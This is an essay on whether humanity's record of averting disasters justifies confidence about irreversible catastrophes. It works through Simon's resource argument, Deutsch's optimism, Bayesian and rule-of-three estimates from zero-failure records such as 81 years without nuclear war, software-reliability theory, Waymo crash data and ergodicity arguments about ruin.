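# Does a record of averted disasters show that human ingenuity will avert the next one?

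## The argument from past success and the reply to it

The argument from past success is that people have escaped many predicted disasters, so human ingenuity will probably deal with the next one too. Its evidence is a track record, meaning a list of past dangers of a given kind and how each turned out. Economists have applied the argument to food, fuel and metals, and others have extended it to dangers of any kind. Critics seldom dispute the list, but they question how much anyone can learn from it about a danger that could end human history, because no list of such dangers includes a failure.

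In its simplest form, the argument extrapolates from past success, but long trends sometimes break. The economist Julian Simon, its best-known defender, gave the number of horses in the United States as an example of a trend that did. The serious versions of the argument therefore include a reason to expect the successes to continue.

### Why shortages have tended to cure themselves

Simon based his reasoning on prices, and set out the steps in the conclusion of *The Ultimate Resource 2* (1996). Population and incomes grow, people want more copper or fuel, and the price rises. The high price gives people an incentive to look for new deposits or a substitute. Most of them fail, as Simon granted in *Resources and Population* (1996), an article for physicists, but eventually some succeed. The price then ends up lower than before the shortage.

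Simon argued that each shortage leaves humanity better off than if it had never happened, because a discovery made under pressure stays available afterwards and benefits people who had no part in making it. Iron is a simple case. According to Econlib, an online economics library, estimates put the world's iron reserves at 19 billion metric tons in 1950. Smelters used 11 billion over the next thirty years, yet known reserves in 1980 came to 93 billion. By 2024 the estimate was 200 billion. Simon bet on this pattern against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, using the prices of five metals, and won, according to the Hoover Institution.

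In *Does Doom Loom?* (1984), an essay for the magazine Reason, Simon borrowed an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek to explain why the mechanism should last. The argument is that societies whose customs favoured survival grew while others dwindled, so the customs people have inherited, such as trade and the storing and teaching of knowledge, mostly create more than they destroy. This gives the falling prices a cause, which supports a forecast better than the price trend alone.

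Simon was fairly careful about how far past success justified confidence in the future. He expected inherited customs to keep working where conditions were "not too different" from those of the past. He also considered whether modern civilisation might contain some fatal "internal contradiction", and named nuclear destruction as one way it could collapse. He then argued that futures markets protect later generations from running out of resources, admitted some doubt about pollution, and did not return to nuclear weapons. In the book he conceded that "war or some new pollution may do us all in".

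War fits the theory badly because the price signal that prompts Simon's searchers may be faint or missing where the stakes are highest. Copper becomes expensive before it runs out because speculators who foresee a shortage buy early to sell later, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, makes the related point in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that the people with most at stake are mostly not yet born and cannot bid for their own survival.

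### What knowledge can do, and by when

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch defends a broader optimism that doesn't depend on markets. Talking to Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), he based it on what he calls a "momentous dichotomy": either the laws of nature forbid a thing, or people can achieve it given the right knowledge. He argues that if people couldn't achieve something even with complete knowledge, that would be a regularity in nature, which the laws of nature could explain, so the thing would be one those laws forbid.

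Harris offered a counterexample in which two surgeons are on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know how to operate, but they have no instruments, and everything on the island is as soft as cheese. Deutsch accepted the case. If the island has no metal, no knowledge present there may be enough to save the patient, just as nobody starting from Earth could reach the nearest star within a year. Physical law imposes such limits on people because of where and when they are.

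This concession about time matters more to the argument than the dichotomy does. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch describes optimism as a way of explaining failure, "not prophesying success". People fail, he writes, because "we did not know enough, in time." He told Harris that nothing guarantees that civilisation or the species will survive, only that they can. He also thinks that for almost all of their existence humans had the capacity for science but lived in cultures that stifled it, and that this could happen again.

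Deutsch's claim is about what is possible, so it is compatible with either a high or a low chance of disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker draws more from it, and in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* he credits Deutsch with a rational basis for expecting progress. But moving from "people can solve this" to "people probably will" requires knowing how fast the relevant knowledge arrives compared with the danger. A theory might supply that, but without one the optimist must again rely on the track record.

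### Three objections that come apart

Critics of the argument make three claims, and it helps to keep them separate.

- A zero-failure record, meaning a track record in which the feared event has never happened, is weak evidence about rare events.
- An irreversible catastrophe allows no correction afterwards. As the philosopher Toby Ord put it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, "if it happens once, there's no way back".
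- Only survivors can consult the record, so it may look better than the danger deserves.

The claim that a record without failures is weak evidence can hold even when the other claims don't. A river town that has gone thirty years without a flood has little evidence about the sort of flood that comes once in two centuries. But after a flood the residents could rebuild behind a higher wall, and even if the water drowned them all, people in the next valley would know about it.

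A large asteroid impact could be an irreversible catastrophe, leaving no chance to correct mistakes afterwards. But the weakness of humanity's survival record as evidence hardly matters here, because astronomers can track asteroids and comets directly. Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe from an asteroid or comet within a century at about one in a million, a figure that appears in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*.

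Critics therefore have to support each of these three claims separately, and optimists have to answer each one.

### Disasters that people recover from, and those they do not

The Black Death killed about one in three Europeans, and the two world wars killed tens of millions of people. Each time, the survivors rebuilt, and their descendants became far richer than the people who had lived through the disaster. Such events are recoverable failures because, however many people they kill, the survivors can learn and try again.

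Leigh expresses the contrast using economists' usual formula for welfare, which adds up what people get from consumption over time. He multiplies each moment's welfare by a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. Consumption falls in a plague or a war and later recovers, but after extinction the survival term stays at 0.

Humanity could lose its future without going extinct, so philosophers use the wider term "existential catastrophe", which Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, quotes this in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) and asks what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, then a world dictatorship with a one per cent chance of being overthrown destroys no potential, because the good future remains possible. That seems wrong.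 Greaves prefers to use expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On this approach, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests 90 per cent as a threshold, and thinks 50 would also be reasonable.

This includes several outcomes short of extinction. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small remnant of humanity at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the whole world. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support.

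Greaves also notes that a loss of expected value need not be permanent. A few decades of astronomical suffering could be as great a loss as extinction, even if life then returned to normal. She thinks one might add a condition of permanence to exclude such unrealistic cases. An argument about track records has a stronger reason to add it, because permanence determines whether anyone can learn from the failure. An irreversible catastrophe is therefore a disaster from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction or permanent collapse. "Never" has to allow for a very small chance of recovery, as in the example of the dictatorship with a one per cent chance of escape.

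### How to weigh a record

Much of the probability vocabulary that helps in following this dispute goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century minister whose rule let people reason in numbers about events before any run of repeated trials. Hear This Idea points out that this matters for dangers to all of humanity because they have few or no precedents, so nobody can infer their probability from how often they have happened.

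The prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before counting the evidence in question. A driver whose car will not start on a cold morning might think a flat battery and a broken starter motor equally probable. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The driver tries the headlamps and finds them dim, which is, say, nine times as probable with a flat battery. Bayes's rule then gives the new odds:

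new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Even odds become nine to one in favour of the battery.

Suppose that a global danger has a 1 per cent chance of striking in a century on one hypothesis and a 10 per cent chance on another. A quiet century has a probability of 99 per cent on the first and 90 per cent on the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Someone who began undecided between them should now assign the first a probability of about 52 per cent. A quiet century all but rules out a danger that strikes one year in ten, but it does little to distinguish a small risk from a very small one, so an estimate in that range depends mostly on the prior.

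Deutsch would object to assigning probabilities to doom at all. In the dialogue with Walker, he argues that such a number describes what somebody believes, while the real probability is unknowable. Pinker is more favorable to these estimates, and cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which forecasters who put numbers on their beliefs and regularly revised them did better than pundits. Deutsch may well be right that such numbers are often mistaken for knowledge, but the result about the quiet century doesn't depend on trusting anyone's prior. Whatever a person believed beforehand, evidence that both hypotheses strongly predicted should barely change that belief.

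A record can also mislead because the danger changes. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the feared event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A ninety-year-old has survived much longer than a thirty-year-old but has a much higher hazard rate for death. If new technology raises humanity's hazard rate, a long safe past offers little reassurance about the future. If wealth and knowledge lower it, people are safer than the record suggests. Simon's theory supports a falling rate where resources are concerned. Leigh worries that modern economies may be better at producing dangerous capabilities than safeguards.

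Another issue is the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to predict the next one. Simon gives an example in *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, the first chapter of his book. A chain that wants to know the cost of another hamburger shop can average the costs of the shops it has recently built, while a firm with no experience of a project has to work out the cost part by part. Simon's test for relying on past data is whether past and future belong to "the same statistical universe".

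Simon's test is a good one, and critics can use it too. The next copper shortage plausibly belongs with earlier shortages of copper, tin and oil. It is much less clear that a nuclear war does, and by Simon's own rule someone without a relevant record has to examine the mechanism. Ord's estimates for the next century show how much the choice of comparison matters. He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and about 1 in 6 from human causes. These are judgements, not measurements, but humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes throughout their history and with nuclear weapons only since 1945.

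Survivorship bias is the error of treating cases that survived as typical of all cases. Someone who asks only the owners of thriving restaurants whether to borrow heavily and open one will hear that it worked out well. Simon came close to this error in the Reason essay when he argued that "we would not still be here" if people had used up their resources faster than they created them. This is true, but it shows only that the surviving line of humanity did not ruin itself, not how many such lines would have done so.

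The record for smaller societies includes some failures. Leigh retells the writer Jared Diamond's account of the Norse settlers of Greenland, who kept relying on cattle and hay as the climate cooled, while the nearby Inuit lived by fishing and hunting. The settlement vanished, although the Inuit had knowledge that would have helped. Humanity as a whole has no neighbour to compare with, and some researchers think its record understates the risk of catastrophes that would have left no observers, an effect called the "anthropic shadow".

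### Usually, or reliably enough

The history of metals is good evidence that ingenuity usually works, but this is easy to confuse with the claim that ingenuity works reliably enough when one failure is final. Simon's own statements of his thesis concern averages: humans "on average build a bit more than they destroy", and one step backward leads to about 1.0001 steps forward. Such an average is consistent with a great many failures. Failure is even part of the mechanism Simon describes, since most of the people prompted by a rising price to look for an answer do not find one.

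Suppose people use their ingenuity to avert 99 of every 100 dangers. That would be an excellent record if the dangers were recoverable. But if each failure were final, and the dangers were independent, people would have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred of them. For a 90 per cent chance, their failure rate would have to be no more than about one in 950. A record of a few dozen successes does little to distinguish between these two failure rates.

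For an irreversible danger, the evidence has to support the stronger claim that ingenuity is reliable enough when one failure is final, though not that it never fails. How reliable is enough depends on the alternatives, and doing without new knowledge is dangerous too. Deutsch told Harris that, without technology, he would die within hours in Oxford in December. But the evidence still has to concern how often people fail against irreversible dangers, which falling copper prices don't measure.

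## What a record without failures can prove

There have been no failures against irreversible dangers so far, so counting them can't show how often people fail. Statisticians have several ways to estimate a failure rate from a count of zero. These methods give fairly similar answers about which rates are too high to believe, but much less similar answers about which low rate is right. This disagreement is a problem because low rates are the ones that matter when a single failure is final.

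Nuclear war is a convenient example, although it need not be an irreversible catastrophe. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, a span of 81 years as of 2026. Suppose that each of those years had the same chance of nuclear war, and that the outcome of one year did not affect the next. Both assumptions are doubtful, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

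### The highest rate that fits the record

Call the annual chance of nuclear war p. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce so long a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they keep is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of the right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of the left-hand side is close to −np. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 1,500 patients take a new drug and none has a bad reaction, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 500 for the rate of bad reactions. For 81 years without nuclear war, the upper limit is 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent a year.

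The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above 3.7 per cent, a clean record this long would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 3.7 per cent, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Calculating that probability requires a prior.

The limit isn't very reassuring in any case, because at 3.7 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next century would be about 98 per cent.

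### Two ways of being ignorant

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a single best estimate while considering how sure anyone can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that, before any evidence, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally probable. After n clean years, each value gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, the chance that it would produce such a run. The weighted average is

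∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession, and for 81 years it gives 1/83, or 1.2 per cent a year. The answer is the same as if someone had added two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear war and one without, and then taken a plain average.

Without the imaginary war, the estimate would be zero. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, designed so that the answer would not depend on whether someone expressed the unknown as a probability or, say, as odds. It gives more weight to values near 0 and near 1, and in effect adds half a war and half a peaceful year. The estimate becomes 0.5/82, or 0.6 per cent a year.

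Both estimates fall with each year without a nuclear war, but Laplace's stays about twice as high as Jeffreys's however long the record grows, so waiting does not settle the disagreement. Averaged over all the rates that remain possible, the chance of nuclear war within the next hundred years is about 55 per cent with Laplace's prior and 33 per cent with Jeffreys's.

Neither prior looks much like what an informed person would have believed in 1945. Laplace's gives a 90 per cent probability to annual rates above 10 per cent, which is a strong assumption for a prior meant to represent ignorance.

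### What 81 years can and cannot tell apart

The likelihood ratio avoids the choice of a prior, because it only compares how well different rates predict the record.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.99% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

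The top of this table supports the optimists. A forecast that nuclear war will probably come within a decade implies an annual rate of about 10 per cent, and at that rate the world had about one chance in 5,000 of reaching 2026 without one. The record favours a rate of 1 per cent over one of 10 per cent by more than 2,000 to 1, which is exceptionally strong for historical evidence.

But the clean record favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about 2 to 1, and it barely distinguishes 0.1 per cent from 0.01 per cent. These rates have very different consequences, as the right-hand column shows. The record would have to stay clean for about 330 years, until roughly 2276, to favour 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by 20 to 1.

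Two people who disagree about the risk of nuclear war can see 81 years pass without one and still disagree almost as much. Suppose that in 1945 both think the annual chance is either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The pessimist gives 90 per cent probability to the higher rate, and the optimist gives 90 per cent to the lower. The pessimist therefore puts the chance of a nuclear war in any given century at 58 per cent, and the optimist puts it at 15 per cent. After 81 years without a war, if both revise their beliefs correctly, the pessimist's estimate for the next century falls to 53 per cent and the optimist's to 12 per cent.

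### If the danger changes

When the hazard rate varies from year to year, a clean record limits only the sum of the yearly rates, H, and doesn't show in which years the danger was high. The chance of such a record is about e^−H, so the rule of three becomes an upper limit of about 3 on H.

Suppose the hazard rate stayed at 1 per cent throughout, climbed steadily from zero in 1945 to 2 per cent today as more countries acquired weapons, or fell steadily from 2 per cent to zero as leaders learned caution. In each case H is 0.81 and the chance of a clean record was about 44 per cent, so the record is not evidence for any of these histories over the others. But they lead to very different forecasts. The chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years is 63 per cent if the rate stays constant, about 96 per cent if it keeps climbing at the same pace, and close to zero if it has fallen to nothing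 and stays there.

One response is to count only the years that resemble the present. If the end of the Cold War in 1991 transformed the danger, that leaves 35 years, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 8.6 per cent a year. This is higher than the limit from the full record, even if the danger has fallen, because it is based on fewer years.

The years are not really separate trials either, because most of them began with the same leaders, alliances and warning systems as the year before. Eighty-one such years probably provide less evidence than 81 independent trials would.

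### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers ran into the same difficulty when they began to rely on software to control aircraft. Civil aviation commonly requires that a given cause produce fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what it would take to show that software meets this requirement.

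They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer with no prior preference among failure rates. The chance that the program runs for a further t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A period without failures therefore justifies even odds that the next period of the same length will also be free of them. To justify even odds of a billion hours without failure, we would first have to observe a billion such hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, 81 years without nuclear war justify even odds of 81 more.

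Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running ten copies side by side would wait 114,155 years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years. The calculation is for a constant failure rate, and they noted that a changing rate would require even more testing.

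A strong prior belief gets around the problem, but only by assuming most of the answer. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who, after 1,000 hours without a failure, wants to give the program a 50 per cent chance of lasting another million. In one version of the calculation, before the test began, the observer already had to give the program a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours, so the test added only four percentage points.

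The software may still be safe. Some products are very reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that engineers might build such a system but be unable to know how reliable it was until it had been in use for a very long time. An optimist about nuclear war, or about human ingenuity in general, could likewise be right without having the evidence to show it.

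Littlewood and Strigini also considered methods of building software, a case closer to the argument from past success. If a method has worked in all n projects that used it, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the rule of succession gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will work next time. By the same rule, if human ingenuity had averted 50 comparable dangers without a failure, the chance of it failing against the next would be 1 in 52, which is far too high if people could not recover from that failure.

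That figure still depends on the choice of reference class, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity even between software projects.

People who learn from each failure are not just repeating the same trial, and their failure rate can fall. Software improves this way too, but with diminishing returns. In tests of one military command system, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If societies learn in a similar way, their record of improvement comes mostly from dangers that strike often, and is weak evidence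 about those that have yet to strike.

### Assuming as little as possible

Because the prior matters so much, some engineers have tried to specify as little of it as they can. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, for instance 80 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao and colleagues recommend this method for records with few or no failures, because a complete prior then adds assumptions that nobody can justify, and the result is "seriously sensitive" to them.

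Their theorem also applies to the nuclear example. Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident that the annual chance of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent or less, has no further opinion, and wants to claim that it is no more than 1 per cent. The least favourable prior places half the probability at exactly 0.1 per cent and the other half just above 1 per cent. After 81 years without nuclear war, this person can be 68 per cent confident in the claim. The increase comes entirely from the likelihood ratio, and it is small because such a record is only about twice as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

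Caution of this kind requires far more evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares it with a uniform prior like Laplace's. With the uniform prior, a program had to handle 4,602 requests without failing before an assessor could be 99 per cent sure that it would handle the next 46. The conservative version keeps only the probabilities that the same prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate. The program then needed between about 39,000 and 47,000 requests without a failure, depending on the boundaries between the ranges. So in the ordinary calculation, the exact shape of a curve chosen for convenience replaced roughly nine-tenths of the evidence that a careful assessor would ask for.

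If test results may depend on one another, a long run without failures can eventually reduce the confidence an assessor can justify, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). This can happen because one would also expect a very long run of successes from a system whose results tend to repeat, whatever its underlying failure rate. A related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor has grounds for thinking that the system may contain no faults. Those grounds have to come from studying how the system works, since no number of successful tests can supply them.

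The amount of detail in a record also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when the car is in danger. They found that a log that doesn't distinguish between these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use it conservatively. A tally of years without nuclear war is even less detailed, because a year with a close call counts the same as a quiet one.

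### Why driverless cars are easier to judge

Counting works much better for dangers that strike often. By the end of June 2026, the American company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By the company's own analysis, they were involved in 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 such crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. With 180 events, statisticians can estimate a rate to within about 15 per cent, and no reasonable prior would change the conclusion that the cars injure people less often.

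The comparison is Waymo's own, but the company publishes the underlying data, so others can check it. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles, close to Waymo's figure of 82 per cent.

Waymo's cars have had no serious-injury crashes in some areas, but these records differ in how much they prove. In Los Angeles, the cars had none in 67 million miles. The rule of three puts their rate below about 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15, so this record is real evidence that the cars are safer. In the Atlanta area, they had none in 8.6 million miles. The upper limit there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, and human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having no such crashes over the same distance.

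Deaths are rarer still. Human drivers in the United States are involved in about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without one before anyone could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that they do better. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on the design of self-driving cars, gives 275 million. Waymo's fleet has now driven nearly that far, but that figure applies only if no fatal crash happens in those miles, and the company says it has too few miles for a statistical test of fatalities.

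Cars are also easier to study than global dangers, because thousands of human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison, and engineers can study each crash and change the software before the next. Even so, Waymo's figures apply only to the conditions in which it collected them, which were surface streets rather than freeways, in cities with hardly any snow. The figures also pool data from many versions of the software, on the assumption that the average is a useful guide to the latest one.

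### What people know besides the count

An optimist's best reply is that people seldom have only a count of past successes. Knowledge of how a danger works can justify a lower estimate of the risk than any feasible record could. The low estimate of the risk from asteroids, for instance, relies on laws of motion that have passed far more tests than humanity has had centuries.

Waymo's researchers did something similar for fatal crashes. They reconstructed crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which human drivers had killed someone, and simulated what Waymo's software would have done. In the simulations, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulation is, and reconstructing human drivers' crashes cannot reveal the kinds that only a computer would cause.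 But the simulations give some evidence about fatal crashes, which Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to provide.

Littlewood and Strigini list several other methods that builders of safety systems use: making a structure stronger than it should ever need to be, keeping the design simple, and changing proven designs only a little at a time. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving a car a simple safety system, separate from its machine-learning software, that does little more than stop the vehicle. Engineers can check such a simple system far more thoroughly than the machine-learning software, and this may justify a strong belief in its safety before the car reaches a public road.

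But that belief needs a source too. Zhao and colleagues would start from the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and then turned out to be sound. Confidence in a mechanism therefore often rests on the track record of its parts or of similar mechanisms, which may be much longer than its own. Optimists can fairly draw on such records. In the nuclear case, the records would have to cover how leaders, officers and warning systems behave under pressure, and they might be less reassuring than 81 years without a nuclear war.

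Modest evidence about each of several safeguards can support a claim of very small risk if the safeguards fail independently. If three programs each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a wrong answer, and harm occurs only when at least two are wrong at once, multiplying the probabilities puts the chance of harm at about three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli stress that this holds only if the programs fail independently. In an experiment they describe, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard, so a case that defeats one programmer is more likely to defeat another.

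Testing may not expose the mistake, either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, programs fail together hundreds of times more often than their designers assume, yet a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. British guidelines for nuclear power stations at the time did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so the plant had to have other protection for when the software failed.

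## Why one irreversible failure differs from many recoverable ones

If the software in a power station fails, another safety system can still shut down the reactor, and if that fails too, engineers elsewhere can study the accident. Humanity as a whole has no such backup. Mathematicians call a condition that a process can never leave an "absorbing state", and extinction is the clearest example. Bankruptcy is another for a gambler who can't borrow, but the casino carries on with other gamblers. The same failures can therefore be final for each member of a group and recoverable for the group, so it matters whose failures a track record includes.

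### Averages that nobody receives

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) describes a game in which the average amount of money grows but most players lose money. A player starts with $1 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads increases the player's money by 50 per cent and tails reduces it by 40 per cent. The average of the two results is $1.05, a gain of 5 per cent per toss. But a head and a tail together turn $1 into 90 cents, and in a long game heads and tails come up about equally often. After 100 tosses, the average over all possible games is about $131, but the typical player has half a cent, and only about 14 per cent of players have more than they started with.

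The average is high because a very few players become enormously rich. It would be the right figure for a large group who tossed separately and shared their money equally after every toss, because each share would grow by about 5 per cent a toss. It is a mistake to apply it to one person who makes the tosses one after another.

The copper prospectors in Simon's theory are much like the sharing group. Most of them find nothing, but everyone can buy the copper that the others find, so the average is a fair guide to what society gets. Human survival works in a similar way. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of extinction risk, attributes the survival of the species to people dying at different times. Everybody dies, but people have children first. Extinction would end all human lives together and leave no other group to continue the species.

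In the coin game, a player with half a cent can in principle recover. An absorbing state, which can't be left once entered, removes that possibility. Suppose each player starts with $1, and heads triples a player's money while tails takes all of it. The average gain is 50 per cent a toss, so after ten tosses the mean across all players is about $58. But on average only one player in 1,024 has any money, and that player has $59,049.

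An absorbing state need not be at zero. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) analyses a growth process that stops for good when it reaches a floor above zero. If the original game had a floor of 50 cents, a quarter of the players would be out after two tosses, with 36 cents each. Had they been able to keep playing, three heads in a row would have turned that into more than $1.20. A disaster that left some people alive, but too few to rebuild, would put humanity below a floor of this kind.

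### How bad is ruin?

Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that people should maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth rather than its average. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that the standard economic theory of choice assumes nothing about repetition. It weights the subjective value of each outcome by its probability, and people can use it for a one-off decision.

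The average growth rate can be a terrible guide to choosing between investments. In one example, someone with $10,000 must choose between two investments that last three rounds. The first is certain to divide the money by 1,000 each round, which leaves less than a cent. The second multiplies it by ten each round, apart from a 1 in 10,000 chance each time of a loss so extreme that almost nothing remains. The second has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of yielding $10 million, and practically everyone would choose it, but the first has the higher average growth rate.

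On the growth-rate measure, a total loss counts as infinitely bad, so no possible gain can make up for even a tiny chance of it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reach much the same position differently in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and any chance of it above zero makes the expected harm infinite too. They therefore reject cost-benefit analysis for such risks and recommend avoiding them at all costs. They restrict this advice to harm that could spread through a whole system, and regard the possible harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited.

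I don't think extinction should be treated as an infinite loss. Almost any policy, including doing nothing, has some tiny chance of ending in extinction, so if every such chance counted as infinitely bad, we couldn't rank the policies. The loss is also finite if humanity would have ended eventually anyway. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent a century and 999 at 0.1 per cent. Extinction would be a far greater loss at the lower risk, but people could still compare it with other losses.

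### The arithmetic of survival

Taleb and colleagues argue more convincingly that small risks of ruin accumulate. Someone who survives a tiny "one-off" risk and considers it reasonable has the same reason to take it again. In their example of a 1 in 10,000 risk, the chance of ruin is about 10 per cent after 1,000 exposures and 63 per cent after 10,000.

If the risks in successive periods are p₁, p₂ and so on, each given survival up to that point, the chance of surviving n periods is

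(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The result depends heavily on whether the risk falls, and how fast.

| Risk in each period | Chance of lasting 10 periods | 100 periods | 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Always 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10%, then 10%/2, 10%/3, 10%/4 and so on | 74% | 59% | 47% |
| 10%, then half as much each period | 81% | 81% | 81% |

With a constant risk, however small, the chance of survival approaches zero over time. With the halving risk, it never falls below about 81 per cent, because the risks of all future periods add up to only 20 per cent. The risk in the third row also keeps falling, but so slowly that the sum of the risks grows without limit. The chance of survival therefore slowly approaches zero, although it is still about 24 per cent after a million periods. It stays above zero in the long run only if the sum of all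 future risks is finite. Taleb and colleagues' claim that repeated risks lead to certain ruin is therefore correct for a constant risk, but not for one that falls quickly enough.

As with the years since 1945, a record without failures is weak evidence of which case applies. Even 100 periods without a failure would favour the halving risk over a constant 1 per cent risk by only about 2 to 1.

Calm misled people in this way in finance. Economic figures from the 1980s onwards were so stable that economists named the period "the great moderation". Taleb and colleagues point out that financial firms were meanwhile becoming more dependent on one another, so one failure could spread to the rest. People who judged the danger by the recent figures were unprepared for the crash of 2008.

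The longer humanity is to survive, the lower the risk of extinction per century must be. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates that even a one in 100 million chance of lasting another billion years would require a constant risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many of the philosophers who stress the importance of the far future put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly 100,000 times higher.

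### Learning without the final error

People usually make dangerous things safer by learning from accidents. Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that they cannot do this with a disaster that destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. He wrote that human attitudes to danger come from long experience with recurring hazards such as wild animals, poisonous foods, epidemics and car accidents. With an irreversible catastrophe, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before such a catastrophe has ever happened.

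People cannot learn from a final error, but they may still learn from smaller ones. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. He adds that most of the serious risks have no such precedent.

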